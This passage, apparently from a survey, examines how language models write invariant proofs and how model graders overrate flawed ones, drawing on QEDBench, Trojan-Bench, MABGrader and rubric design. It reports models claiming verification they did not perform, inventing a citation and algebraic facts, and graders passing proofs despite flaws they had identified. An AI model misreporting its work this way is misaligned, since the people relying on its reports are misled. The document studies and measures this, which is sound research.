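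One problem from 2024 is to find every positive integer n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. The only answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking off, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that no larger n works, writing "After careful examination of the constraints", although it had shown no such examination.

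When n is at least 3, the missing proof is a parity argument. Since 2aⁿ and 4cⁿ are even, 3bⁿ is even, so b is even and 3bⁿ is a multiple of 8. Then 2aⁿ is a multiple of 4, so a is even. That makes 4cⁿ a multiple of 8, so c is even. Halving a, b and c gives a smaller solution, and repeating this would produce an endless sequence of decreasing positive integers, which is impossible.

This argument fails for n = 2 because c may be odd, but remainders on division by 3 work instead. The remainder of 2a² is 0 or 2, and that of 4c² is 0 or 1. The two remainders must be equal because 3b² is a multiple of 3, so both are 0. Thus a and c are multiples of 3, which makes 3b² a multiple of 9 and b a multiple of 3. Dividing a, b and c by 3 gives a smaller solution, as before. The model wrote the phrase about careful examination in place of both arguments.

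Arcuschin and colleagues also asked whether the models could recognise these shortcuts. In a separate chat, each model judged the steps of its own solutions:

| Model | Correct answers | Answers with a confirmed shortcut | Of these, flagged by the model itself | Other answers it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 13 | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 114 | 5 | 5 | 47 |
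| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 172 | 2 | 2 | 34 |

Arcuschin and colleagues take this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. The first row is less impressive than it looks, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet also flagged 40 of the other 56 answers. It was more discriminating with individual steps, flagging 17 of the 21 confirmed bad steps and about 7% of the rest, but most of the steps it flagged were not confirmed shortcuts.

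The selection of cases also favours Claude. A shortcut could be confirmed only if the thinking version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had flagged it first, so it is less surprising that the same model could identify it again. A model that identifies an error in a separate chat also may not have detected it while writing.

The shortcuts were systematic. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same 13 problems twice more, 17 of the 26 solutions contained a shortcut. Only five of those 17 reached the right answer, so the model often took a shortcut without having the correct answer.

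Another experiment shows more directly that a model can settle on an answer before it writes the reasons. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple programs that read information from a network's internal activity. In DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, the probes could often identify the final answer well before the written reasoning revealed it, mainly on easy recall questions. On difficult multi-step science questions, the text looked more like genuine reasoning, and when a model changed course in the text, the answer the probes detected usually shifted too.

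A famous tiling puzzle may resemble the recall questions that Boppana and colleagues tested, and an unfamiliar invariant problem may resemble the difficult ones. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work consistent with this, where written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. But Boppana and colleagues tested questions with definite answers, so applying their result to proofs is a guess.

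A model can also commit early to a claim about an unfamiliar question. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes mathematicians asking whether an upper bound was the best possible. GPT-5 kept answering that it essentially was and gave a series of faulty arguments, including an invented answer attributed to a question-and-answer site. One argument contained the beginnings of the right idea, and when the mathematicians challenged it, GPT-5 produced a correct proof of a lower bound.

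### Telling a known gap from an unknown one

If the model can detect the gap in its proof, rewarding honest self-assessment may be enough to make the model report or repair it. Otherwise, the model first needs a better way of checking its proofs.

A model's confidence rating is a poor test. In a task about filling gaps in proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found models that called a gap unfillable because the problem was too complex for them, yet reported high confidence in that answer. Asking the model to check its own proof is also unreliable. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for research mathematics, reports that a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs even when it checked them in a separate call.

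A better test would state two similar-looking claims without proof, one true and one false, such as the two claims about gcds in the blackboard problem. A model that rejects every unproved claim would fail, as would one that accepts any claim with familiar wording. To pass, a model would have to identify the claim about the exponents as true but unproved and then prove it, and refute the claim about the numbers with a counterexample.

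Passing would show that the model can find the gap when someone points to the claim. To learn whether it could have reported the gap while writing, researchers could give it the original problem again and promise more credit for an admitted gap than for a hidden one. If it then marked only the unproved steps, the information was available to it the first time.

Probes could test the same thing without relying on what the model writes. Researchers would train a probe on steps known to be justified or unjustified, then apply it when the model writes "by parity" in a new problem. If the probe could distinguish sound uses from unsound ones, the network would contain information about the gap that the write-up omits. A failed probe would be weaker evidence, since the information might be present in a form the probe could not detect.

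## Why model graders accept convincing but wrong proofs

Rewarding whole proofs helps only if the grader finds the gaps in them. Experts are too slow and expensive to mark the thousands of proofs that training and large tests produce, so researchers mostly use language models. Model graders can give a proof too much or too little credit, but when given a rubric, most of those tested give bad proofs too much. A proof that names the right principle without showing that it holds is easy to overrate.

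### What a grader receives and returns

A model grader's prompt contains the problem and the proof to be marked. It may also contain a reference solution, which is one correct proof, and a rubric. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a prompt with both the full setting and a prompt with neither the blind setting. In the blind setting, the grader has to work out what a correct proof would need.

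The grader returns a mark, usually from 0 to 7, and a justification. MathArena prompts its grader to give points and a reason for each line of the rubric, so the total is the sum of points decided separately. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* introduced ProofGrader, which is prompted to give one overall mark, an assessment and a list of errors.

The simplest check on a grader is its bias, the average of its marks minus the human ones. But a grader that is three points too generous on half the proofs and three points too harsh on the other half has no bias at all. Researchers therefore also report quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement on ordered grades and penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

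κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49.

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of proofs that got i from the human and j from the model. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if each grader gave the same marks but assigned them to proofs at random. A disagreement of seven points has weight 1, and one of a single point has weight 1/49. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1, and chance-level agreement gives κ = 0.

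Suppose a human scores four proofs 0, 0, 7 and 7. A model that scores them 0, 7, 7 and 7 has κ = 0.5, while one that scores them 0, 1, 7 and 7 has κ = 0.99. A model that gives all four full marks has κ = 0, even though two of its marks are right. Kappa is therefore useful for detecting a grader that accepts everything.

### Flawed proofs that graders pass

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, ICML 2026) is the largest comparison of model graders with experts. Five models wrote proofs for 272 university problems in ten subjects, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking them. Seven models then marked the same proofs. Marks ran from 0 to 1, and a proof needed at least 0.9 to pass, which allowed a small oversight but not an error. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

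Gonzalez and colleagues measured how often model graders passed proofs that experts had failed, which they call the leniency rate. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of these proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, which agreed most closely with the experts overall, passed 38.0%.

A grader's overall pass rate can hide these mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of proofs, the closest to the experts' figure, but it passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts failed and failed 12.3% of those they passed. Out of 1,000 proofs, that means passing about 128 bad ones and failing about 83 good ones, and these errors mostly cancel in the total.

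Average marks were also too high. The experts averaged 0.795, compared with 0.830 for GPT-5.2 Pro, 0.855 for Gemini 3.0 Pro, 0.878 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.901 for Llama 4 Maverick. The largest inflation in a single subject was 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen and 0.36 for Llama, the last two in combinatorics.

Several models also wrote their worst proofs in combinatorics. By the experts' marks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 100% of the differential equations problems but 27.3% of the combinatorics problems. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 100% and 72.7% respectively, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 scored 9.1% in combinatorics. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that proofs about differential equations often follow a recipe, while combinatorics requires constructing something new. The combinatorics percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, so that set may have as few as 11 problems.

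Two of the graders were thus most generous in a subject where many proofs were bad. This is partly because graders can't give a perfect proof too high a mark, so a subject with more bad proofs leaves more room for inflated marks. Leniency rates for each subject would separate this effect from any extra leniency by the graders, but the published rates cover all subjects together.

In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were too harsh, marking about 0.15 below the experts, who allowed proofs to omit standard steps. Making graders stricter everywhere would worsen this, since they would also reject proofs that leave only routine cases to the reader.

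### Finding a flaw without deducting for it

Some graders identified a fatal flaw and still gave credit. On an analysis problem that asked for a function with a certain property, GPT-5.2 Pro correctly explained why the function in one answer lacked that property, then gave the answer 0.5. It also gave 0.25 or 0.5 to several submissions that contained only the problem statement and an error message from a solver timeout. Another submission answered a question about Venn diagrams with a proof about infinite graphs, and got 0.25 for being coherent.

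These explanations are weak evidence of how the graders reached their marks, because in the main experiment each grader first gave only a number and was asked for reasons in a second prompt. But Gonzalez and colleagues also let graders write a critique before or after deciding, and the critiques often described a serious flaw in a proof that the grader still passed or marked too generously. So part of the problem is that graders don't take off enough marks for flaws they can identify.

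Appearance had a smaller effect. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick gave somewhat higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical notation, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16, so notation would account for less than 3% of the variation in their marks. Notation had no significant effect on GPT-5.2 Pro's marks. Graders also showed almost no preference for proofs by models from their own developer once the analysis controlled for proof quality.

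Some of the rubrics explicitly penalised answers that named a principle without giving an argument. One problem asks for a path through a network in which large sets of points have many neighbours, a property called expansion. Its rubric gives only 0.25 to an answer that says "by expansion there is a path" without building the path step by step. A proof that says only "by parity this is impossible" has the same gap.

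Graders may not follow such instructions. Gonzalez and colleagues compared this kind of rubric with a stricter one, which also penalises the use of advanced theorems that a student would have to derive. With the stricter rubric, Llama's leniency rate fell only from 74.8% to 72.1%, and GPT-5.2 Pro's from 38.0% to 34.4%. They conclude that graders are largely insensitive to rubrics. The test supports a narrower claim, because both rubrics already penalised missing logic and differed mostly in which theorems they allowed.

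### Planted errors

Ospanov and colleagues tested graders on Trojan-Bench, a set of 48 solutions designed to be hard to mark. They made the set by altering correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO so that they would lose particular points on the rubric. The planted errors include logical gaps, misapplied theorems and missing justifications, and the text around them still reads like a correct proof.

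Two experts marked all 48 independently, with a kappa of 0.76, and then agreed on a final mark for each. No model reached 0.70 against these final marks, even with the rubric and the reference solution. That is the level which one guideline on automated marking in education treats as acceptable. Without the rubric and reference, the best result was 0.53. The table shows eight of the graders, each marking every proof 16 times and returning its most frequent mark:

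| Grader | Kappa, full setting | Bias, full setting | Kappa, blind setting | Bias, blind setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 0.65 | +0.10 | 0.49 | −1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (thinking) | 0.63 | −0.54 | 0.42 | −1.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | +0.98 | 0.47 | −0.56 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.48 | +1.35 | 0.51 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.33 | +1.58 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.42 | −1.00 |
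| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | +3.04 | 0.25 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.79 |

With only 48 solutions, small differences between graders are weak evidence that one is better than another. The comparison with people probably makes the models look better than they are, because when two experts agree on a final mark, each expert's first mark is normally closer to that final mark than to the other's first mark.

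The rubric raised agreement for the strongest graders but lowered it for GPT-5 Mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-8B. Five of the eight graders marked too low on average without a rubric. Seven of the eight marked higher with it, and GPT-5 and Kimi went from marking too low on average to marking too high.

### The cupcake proof with the wrong graph

Solutions to Problem 6 of the 2025 USAMO, the cupcake problem, show that a wrong proof can use nearly the same words as a correct one. At least n cupcakes stand in a circle, and each of n people assigns every cupcake a value of zero or more. Each person can divide the circle into n groups of neighbouring cupcakes, each worth at least 1 to them. The task is to prove that the cupcakes can be distributed so that everyone gets a share they value at 1 or more.

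In a correct proof, Ann, one of the n people, divides the circle into n groups that are each worth at least 1 to her. The proof then links each person to every group worth at least 1 to them, so Ann is linked to every group. If everyone can take a different group that they are linked to, the problem is solved. Otherwise, by Hall's theorem, some of the people, including Ann, can each take a group that is worth at least 1 to them and less than 1 to everyone who remains. They leave with their groups, and the argument repeats with the others.

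To start again, the proof needs a preservation step showing that each person who remains can still divide the remaining cupcakes into as many good groups as there are people left. Suppose Bob remains, and someone leaves with a group worth less than 1 to him. That group can't contain a whole group from Bob's own division, so it overlaps at most two neighbouring groups of his. If it overlaps two, they were worth at least 2 together, so Bob can join their leftovers into one group worth more than 1. If it overlaps only one, he joins the leftovers to a neighbouring group. Either way, the number of Bob's groups and the number of people both fall by one.

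In a flawed version from Trojan-Bench, the graph links each person to single cupcakes worth at least 1 to them, instead of to groups of cupcakes. Suppose two people share four cupcakes, each worth ½ to both people. Both can divide the circle into two pairs worth 1 each, so the conditions hold, and giving each person a pair solves the problem. But no single cupcake is worth 1 to anyone, so the graph has no links. Ann is therefore not connected to everything, and Hall's theorem cannot match anyone to a cupcake. The later paragraphs can still contain the same steps as the correct proof, which apply Hall's theorem, remove people and merge groups.

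The experts gave this solution 0. GPT-5 Mini gave it an average of 5.62 in the full setting, compared with 0.75 in the blind setting, where it identified the definition of the graph as the main fatal flaw. In the full setting, it still gave no points for defining the graph, but it gave partial credit for using Hall's theorem and for reducing the problem, even though it identified both steps as relying on the wrong definition.

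Kimi K2.5 marked a solution to the same problem, also worth 0, even more inconsistently. It averaged 0.69 in the blind setting, where it objected to the graph, the inductive reduction and one of the cases. In the full setting it gave 7 out of 7 in all 16 attempts. It justified this partly by asserting that the "merging operations preserve the invariant," which is exactly the claim a grader needs to check.

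### How a rubric leads to matching phrases

A rubric lists the parts of a correct proof. For the cupcake problem, these include defining a graph, applying Hall's theorem and reducing the problem to fewer people. A flawed proof with the same outline contains the same phrases. Ospanov and colleagues argue that small models look for these phrases line by line, without following an early mistake through the later steps. Applying Hall's theorem to a wrong graph should earn no points, but a grader that scores the theorem as a separate item can still award them.

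The grading question may also raise marks, because a grader asked how many of three points a solution has earned may start from three and subtract a little. The blind setting has no such starting point, so the grader has to judge the proof as a whole.

The same thing could easily happen with an invariant. Suppose the rubric for the chessboard with two missing corners gives two points for using a parity or colouring argument. A grader that matches phrases would award them to "By parity this is impossible," although the reply doesn't count any squares. If the rubric also gives points for concluding that no tiling exists, the grader would award those too.

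This explanation fits the marks, but Ospanov and colleagues chose the examples because they had the largest gaps between the two settings, so most cases are less extreme. The graders' written reasons may also not be what produced the marks. The effect is not confined to small models, although the paper suggests at one point that it is. In another of the paper's examples, Gemini 3 Pro penalised a wrong graph in the cupcake problem but gave full credit for the two later steps, and its most frequent mark was 6 for a proof worth 0.

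### What a reference solution and a rubric add

On ordinary model-written proofs, rubrics help even weak graders. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* tested six graders on ProofBench, a set of 435 solutions to 145 competition problems. Three 2025 models wrote the solutions and experts marked them. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, and the experts judged about 85% of these to be reasonable. The table gives the average distance between the grader's mark and the expert's, in points out of 7:

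| Grader | Neither | Reference only | Rubric only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The rubric reduced the error much more than the reference solution did. Only o3 did better with both than with the rubric alone. With both, o3 had almost no bias, but nearly a quarter of its marks were still more than one point off.

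The difference from Trojan-Bench probably comes from the proofs. A model that fails a problem often writes something unlike the reference solution, so even a grader that only looks for the expected steps will find many of them missing. Trojan-Bench's solutions include those steps but have errors in them. Ospanov and colleagues' results support this explanation. Given a rubric and a reference, and with extended reasoning off, Qwen3.5-9B had a kappa of 0.70 on ProofBench and 0.02 on USAMO solutions with planted errors. Bare appeals to parity are probably closer to the solutions with planted errors, because they use the expected words.

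Grading prompts also differ in how strictly the grader must follow the rubric. ProofGrader's prompt requires the grader to follow it, whereas a similar prompt in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) calls it "advisory guidance, not a script." The looser wording makes the grader less likely to mark down a correct proof that uses an unexpected invariant, but it also leaves more to the judgement of a grader that may be too generous.

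### Repeated grading

ProofGrader runs o3 several times with the rubric and reference solution and combines the marks. Combining them lowered the average error only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.926 points, but the marks still helped choose between proofs. When ProofGrader picked the best of 16 attempts at each problem, the chosen proofs averaged 4.14 points out of 7, compared with 2.48 for a grader that only judged proofs right or wrong and 4.62 for selection by the experts' marks.

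Grading a proof repeatedly removes random errors but not errors that the grader makes every time. On Trojan-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro gave the same mark in all its attempts for 38 of the 48 solutions. Taking the most frequent of 16 marks raised its kappa only from 0.449 to 0.454, and its marks were still about 1.4 points too high. Ospanov and colleagues used settings that make a model's answers vary little, so repetition may have helped less in their test than it would with other settings.

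### Making the grader defend every mark

Ospanov and colleagues' own method, MABGrader, gets variety by changing the question. It works in four steps:

1. The model writes a separate defence of each mark from 0 to 7, assuming each time that this is the right mark.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, rates how fair each defence is from 1 to 5. The method rescales the rating to lie between 0 and 1.
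3. The method chooses which defence to rate again. It picks the mark with the highest value of μ + c√(2 ln t / N), where μ is the average rating so far, N is the number of ratings for that mark, t is the current round and c is 0.25. The second term favours marks with few ratings.
4. After 16 ratings it returns the mark that did best, or the lowest of them if there is a tie.

The rule in the third step comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler with a limited number of tries looks for the best of several slot machines.

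On the flawed cupcake proof, the argument for a score of 0 rested on the correct point that Hall's theorem is meaningless when applied to the wrong graph. The argument for a 6 had to assume that the writer had silently corrected the definition, but the text contained no such correction. MABGrader gave the proof 0, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had usually given it 6.

Over all 48 solutions, the method raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its bias from +1.38 to +0.34. Kappa rose from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.28 to 0.35 for Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which started with the highest kappa of the four, rose only from 0.64 to 0.66.

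Most of the benefit seems to come from the defences rather than the bandit rule. With Qwen3.5-27B, rating every defence five times gave a kappa of 0.56, almost the same as MABGrader's 0.57. The rule mainly reduces the number of ratings needed, from 40 to 16.

The tie rule also makes the method stricter. In one proof with an algebraic error, the defences of 5 and 7 both got the top rating, and only the tie rule produced the experts' mark of 5. The rule could also lower the mark of a correct but terse proof, and with MABGrader, Qwen3.5-27B's marks were almost a full point too low on average. The method also needs a rubric and a reference solution. Ospanov and colleagues chose the value of c using the same 48 solutions on which they report their results.

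Graders can also be trained on flawed proofs. Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 insert errors into correct solutions, then trained Qwen3.5-9B to grade the results. Its kappa on the USAMO solutions rose from 0.02 to 0.35, or to 0.23 when the training set contained no solutions to those problems. The trained model was still a poor grader, but its bias fell from more than three points to less than half a point.

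### Warnings in the prompt, and newer graders

Luong and colleagues, who built the Google DeepMind olympiad tests, also released IMO-GradingBench, which contains 1,000 human gradings of proofs for testing graders. Their grader, ProofAutoGrader, receives a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. It can give only 7, 6, 1 or 0 points, and its prompt warns of solutions that "pretend" to be correct.

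Ospanov and colleagues tried this prompt on Trojan-Bench with other models. Gemini 3 Pro's kappa was 0.44 with this prompt and 0.45 with MathArena's, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's was 0.55 with this prompt and 0.64 with MathArena's. The warning therefore did not make these models noticeably better at spotting planted errors. The lower scores may be partly due to the scale, since the experts could also give 2, 3, 4 or 5.

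Newer models have replaced most of the graders in these studies. The six graders in ProofGrader date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 in QEDBench are also from earlier generations. Trojan-Bench includes DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 5. The leniency rates and kappas therefore do not measure the best graders of late 2026.

The evidence on newer graders is mixed. Human reviewers largely upheld the model graders' marks on the March 2026 USAMO and in ComBench. But the marks Gemini 3.1 Pro gave on that USAMO were much too generous, and model graders overrated both failed proofs from Nvidia's IMO system.

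## What a check of a written invariant proof should require

Graders are less likely to reward familiar phrases if they award each point only for something the answer proves. A small problem shows how to do this. Seven coins show heads, and each move turns over exactly four of them. Can all seven ever show tails? Stange (2023) set the same problem, with cups instead of coins, for a university mathematics course.

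The answer is no, and all three of these replies reach it:

1. "By parity, no."
2. "The number of tails never changes, because every move turns over the same number of coins. It starts at 0 and would have to be 7, so no."
3. "Suppose a move turns over k coins showing tails and 4 − k showing heads. The number of tails changes by (4 − k) − k = 4 − 2k, which is even. It starts at 0, so it is always even, but 7 is odd. So no."

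Final-answer grading gives all three full marks. Only the third is a proof.

### Marks for each obligation

A proof grader can divide seven points among the five obligations of an impossibility proof:

| Obligation | Points | "By parity" | "Never changes" | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define an invariant that can settle the question | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prove that every move preserves it | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
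| Give its value at the start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Give its value at the target | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Draw the conclusion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The second answer correctly gives the number of tails as 0 at the start and 7 at the target. These values get no points here because they would settle the question only if the number of tails never changed, and the first move changes it to 4. The last three points therefore depend on the preservation step. In a problem where computing the values takes effort, a grader could reasonably give some credit for them separately.

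*PACE* (2026), which describes an AI agent for research mathematics, uses a similar rule to score proofs of known theorems. The score is max(0, Σ aⱼ − Σ dₗ), where aⱼ is the credit for part j after an adjustment for the parts it depends on, and each dₗ is a deduction for a further gap. The paper separately reports whether the argument proves the whole theorem, which is useful because a proof that lacks its main step can still get a fairly high score from partial credit.

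### Naming an invariant and proving it

A fourth answer reads, "The number of tails is always even. It starts at 0, and 7 is odd, so no." Its statements are all true and it uses the right quantity, but it doesn't explain why the number of tails stays even. It earns one point for the definition and none for the proof.

In early 2023, ChatGPT stated a correct invariant without a valid proof, in a transcript that Stange (2023) published with the assignment. It claimed that the number of face-up cups is always even, and Stange agreed but objected that it had not proved this. Its reasons were all false. It had claimed that each cup is turned over an even number of times and that the number of face-up cups is always 0, but both claims fail after one move. It then claimed that the numbers of face-up and face-down cups are always equal, which is impossible with seven cups.

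Several recent rubrics distinguish between the two achievements. *RMA* (2026), on another system for research mathematics, uses a scale from 0 to 10 on which a sound strategy with a crucial lemma unproved gets 3 or 4, and a mostly complete argument with a localised gap gets 5 or 6. The fourth answer belongs in the lower group because the preservation step contains almost all of the mathematics in this problem. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes a small model trained to write proofs. Its grading prompt allows credit for an intermediate claim only if the proof justifies it, and gives "conservative partial credit" for a plausible but poorly justified step.

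A rubric can also list what earns no credit. For a 2025 USAMO problem about polynomials, the rubric in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* gives two points for a complete proof of the final lemma and one for a partial proof. It gives no credit for "merely stating theorems" or for specific examples alone. A rubric for the coin problem would likewise give no credit for the word "parity" unless the answer identifies what is odd or even.

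But a rubric written around one proof can misjudge another. Stange gives a second solution that doesn't track the number of face-up cups. Each cup starts face down and must end face up, so it needs an odd number of flips. The total number of flips is then a sum of seven odd numbers, which is odd. But each move adds four flips, so the total is always even.

This proof also has an invariant, the parity of the total number of turns so far. Preservation is almost immediate, since adding 4 to an even number gives an even number. The harder step is showing that the target needs an odd total. A grader should therefore move points to whichever step is harder, rather than keep three for preservation and one for the target value. The experts who marked the proofs for *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation* had similar freedom, since they were told to use the rubric as a reference and to credit valid alternatives.

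Ospanov and colleagues had two experts use a rubric to mark solutions that contained planted errors. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. A one-point difference between two proofs is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Testing the claimed invariant

A program can quickly expose a false invariant by checking every move from every arrangement. If each move turns over four of seven coins, there are 2⁷ = 128 arrangements and 35 possible moves, which makes 4,480 cases. The number of tails changes in 2,800 of them, so it is not invariant. It stays the same in the other 1,680, where the move turns over two heads and two tails. The parity of the number of tails stays the same in all 4,480 cases.

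The program should test every arrangement, including those that no sequence of moves can reach. Otherwise it could accept the claim "at least one coin always shows heads", which is true of every reachable arrangement but only restates what the answer has to prove. If the program tests every arrangement, it will reject this claim as a preserved property, because when three coins show tails, turning over the other four leaves no heads.

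For exactly seven coins, testing all 4,480 combinations proves that the parity is invariant, because no cases remain. Testing can't prove a claim about any number of coins, because a finite number of tests always leaves some cases unchecked. Take the claim that the number of tails is always a multiple of 4, however many coins there are. This is true for four coins, because every move turns over all of them. With five coins, the first move leaves four tails and one head, and turning over the head and three of the tails then leaves two tails. Someone who tested only the four-coin case would have accepted the false claim.

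The smallest cases can be especially uninformative. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) contains 126 competition problems that require an explicit object. One requires an n × n matrix of rank at most 3. Every 2 × 2 matrix satisfies that condition, so the case n = 2 doesn't test it. The paper generally leaves such cases out.

The programmer who translates the written claim into a program may correct it by accident. A programmer who reads "the number of tails never changes" might assume that the writer meant its parity, and the test would pass a wrong answer. "By parity, no" contains no claim to translate, which confirms that it fails the first obligation. Even if the test finds no counterexample, the points for preservation still depend on the argument in the answer.

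### Running a witness

With eight coins, turning over four and then the other four makes all of them show tails in two moves. A program can check this witness without using the model's explanation, by confirming that each move names four different coins, carrying out the moves, and confirming that all eight coins show tails.

ChatGPT gave Stange three sequences of moves for the impossible version with seven cups. The first had seven moves and turned over every cup four times, which put them all back face down. The second had eight moves but turned over cups 5, 6 and 7 four times each, so those three ended face down. The third repeated the first, although ChatGPT had already written that the first failed. Stange found the faults by counting turns, and a program could have rejected each sequence immediately.

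A rejected witness doesn't show that the target is unreachable, since another sequence might work. A valid witness proves only its own case, so the two moves for eight coins don't show what happens with ten. An answer that claims a general method has to prove that the method always works. ComBench therefore grades the written proof as well as running the witness.

The program must also be able to read the answer. OpenAI's o3-mini often gave constructions in a format the MATHCONSTRUCT program could not parse. Its accuracy improved by 15% when it got feedback on the format and could try again. Without that feedback, the test would have counted formatting errors as mathematical ones.

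### Altered versions of the problem

Small changes to the coin problem change both the answer and the kind of proof it needs:

| Version | Possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seven coins, four per move, all tails | No | The number of tails stays even |
| Eight coins, four per move, all tails | Yes, in two moves | Turn over coins 1–4, then 5–8 |
| Six coins, four per move, all tails | Yes, in three moves | Turn over coins 1, 2 and 3 every time, with 4, then 5, then 6 |
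| Seven coins, three per move, all tails | Yes, in three moves | Turn over coin 1 every time, with 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, then 6 and 7 |
| Four coins, four per move, exactly two tails | No | All four coins always show the same side |

A model that recites "By parity, no" gets the three solvable versions wrong. One of these is NRICH's published puzzle *Seven Flipped*, which asks for the smallest number of moves needed to turn over seven mats, three at a time. Three is the minimum because two moves can turn over at most six mats. Each move flips an odd number of mats, so the parity of the number turned over changes with every move and the original obstruction no longer applies.

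The last version tests for the opposite mistake, which is answering yes whenever the parity matches. Two is even, so parity allows exactly two tails, but each move turns over all four coins, so the number of tails is always 0 or 4. A model that makes this mistake would still get the other four versions right.

Balunović and colleagues used variations in this way on their construction problems, mostly by changing the numbers. The best of the 14 models they tested, o3-mini, had an average accuracy of 53.8% but solved every variation of only 34.9% of the problems. Some drop is inevitable, because getting several answers right is harder than getting one right. A Gemini model was almost always right on trivially small versions and got worse as the required answers got longer, partly because long answers leave more room for slips. A failure with 80 coins might therefore be a copying error in a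 list of moves, so it is fairer to compare versions of about the same size.

Whoever alters a problem must also work out the new answer and give it to the grader. Otherwise the grader may penalise a correct answer, as happened when Gonzalez and colleagues asked for a proof of an "if and only if" statement that was false in one direction. Advanced models found a counterexample, and model graders marked them down for it. Gemini 3.0 Pro gave 0.9 out of 1, although it judged the solver's insight superior to the question. On another false statement, models invented algebraic facts to complete the proof, and nearly every leading grader gave them 0.9. If someone changed seven coins to eight but kept the instruction "prove that this is impossible", such a grader might reward a memorised proof of the original problem and penalise the two-move solution that disproves the claim.

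### Repeated attempts

One good answer doesn't show that a model will succeed again. For MathArena, Balunovic and colleagues take four responses to each problem and average the scores. Four responses are enough to compare models over many problems but too few to draw a firm conclusion about one problem. A model that writes a complete proof 80% of the time has about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of succeeding on all four attempts. Fourteen successes in a row would be better evidence that the success rate is above 80%, since a model at 80% would manage that less than 5% of the time.

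An average over four attempts is also imprecise. With a true success rate of one half, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 4), or 25 percentage points. More attempts reduce this error, but the check still needs altered versions of the problem, because a model that has memorised a complete proof for seven coins could reproduce it every time and still fail with eight. Consistent answers don't show that a proof is adequate either, since a model could write "By parity, no" in every attempt and receive no credit.

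### Credit for an admitted gap

Two answers may omit the same step but present the omission differently. One defines the parity of the number of tails and adds, "I have not proved that every move preserves it." The other states that the proof is complete because the parity "clearly" never changes. Both earn one point under the scheme above. If the grader deducts a point for a false claim of completeness, the first answer keeps its point and the second gets none.

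The reward in DeepSeekMath-V2 works on the same principle. Shao and colleagues' prompt states that the worst response is a wrong solution presented as correct, and it allows the model to report faults it could not fix. On contest problems it didn't fully solve, the trained model typically identified the real faults in its proofs.

Giving credit for admitting a gap could encourage a model to attach a vague warning to every proof, such as "Some details may need further justification," which helps neither the reader nor the grader. To prevent this, the admission should identify the missing step and should always earn less than proving it. Shao and colleagues' reward also falls when a model underrates a correct proof, which discourages needless doubt.

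### Separate graders for separate errors

Checking for each of these faults separately may be more reliable than looking for all of them at once. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested such a design in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, IneqMath, covers inequalities, so the results don't measure how often invariant proofs fail. Its 200 test problems, written by people with IMO-level medals, ask for the best constant in an inequality or the relation between two expressions, such as ≥. Each problem has a definite answer, but a solution also needs sound steps.

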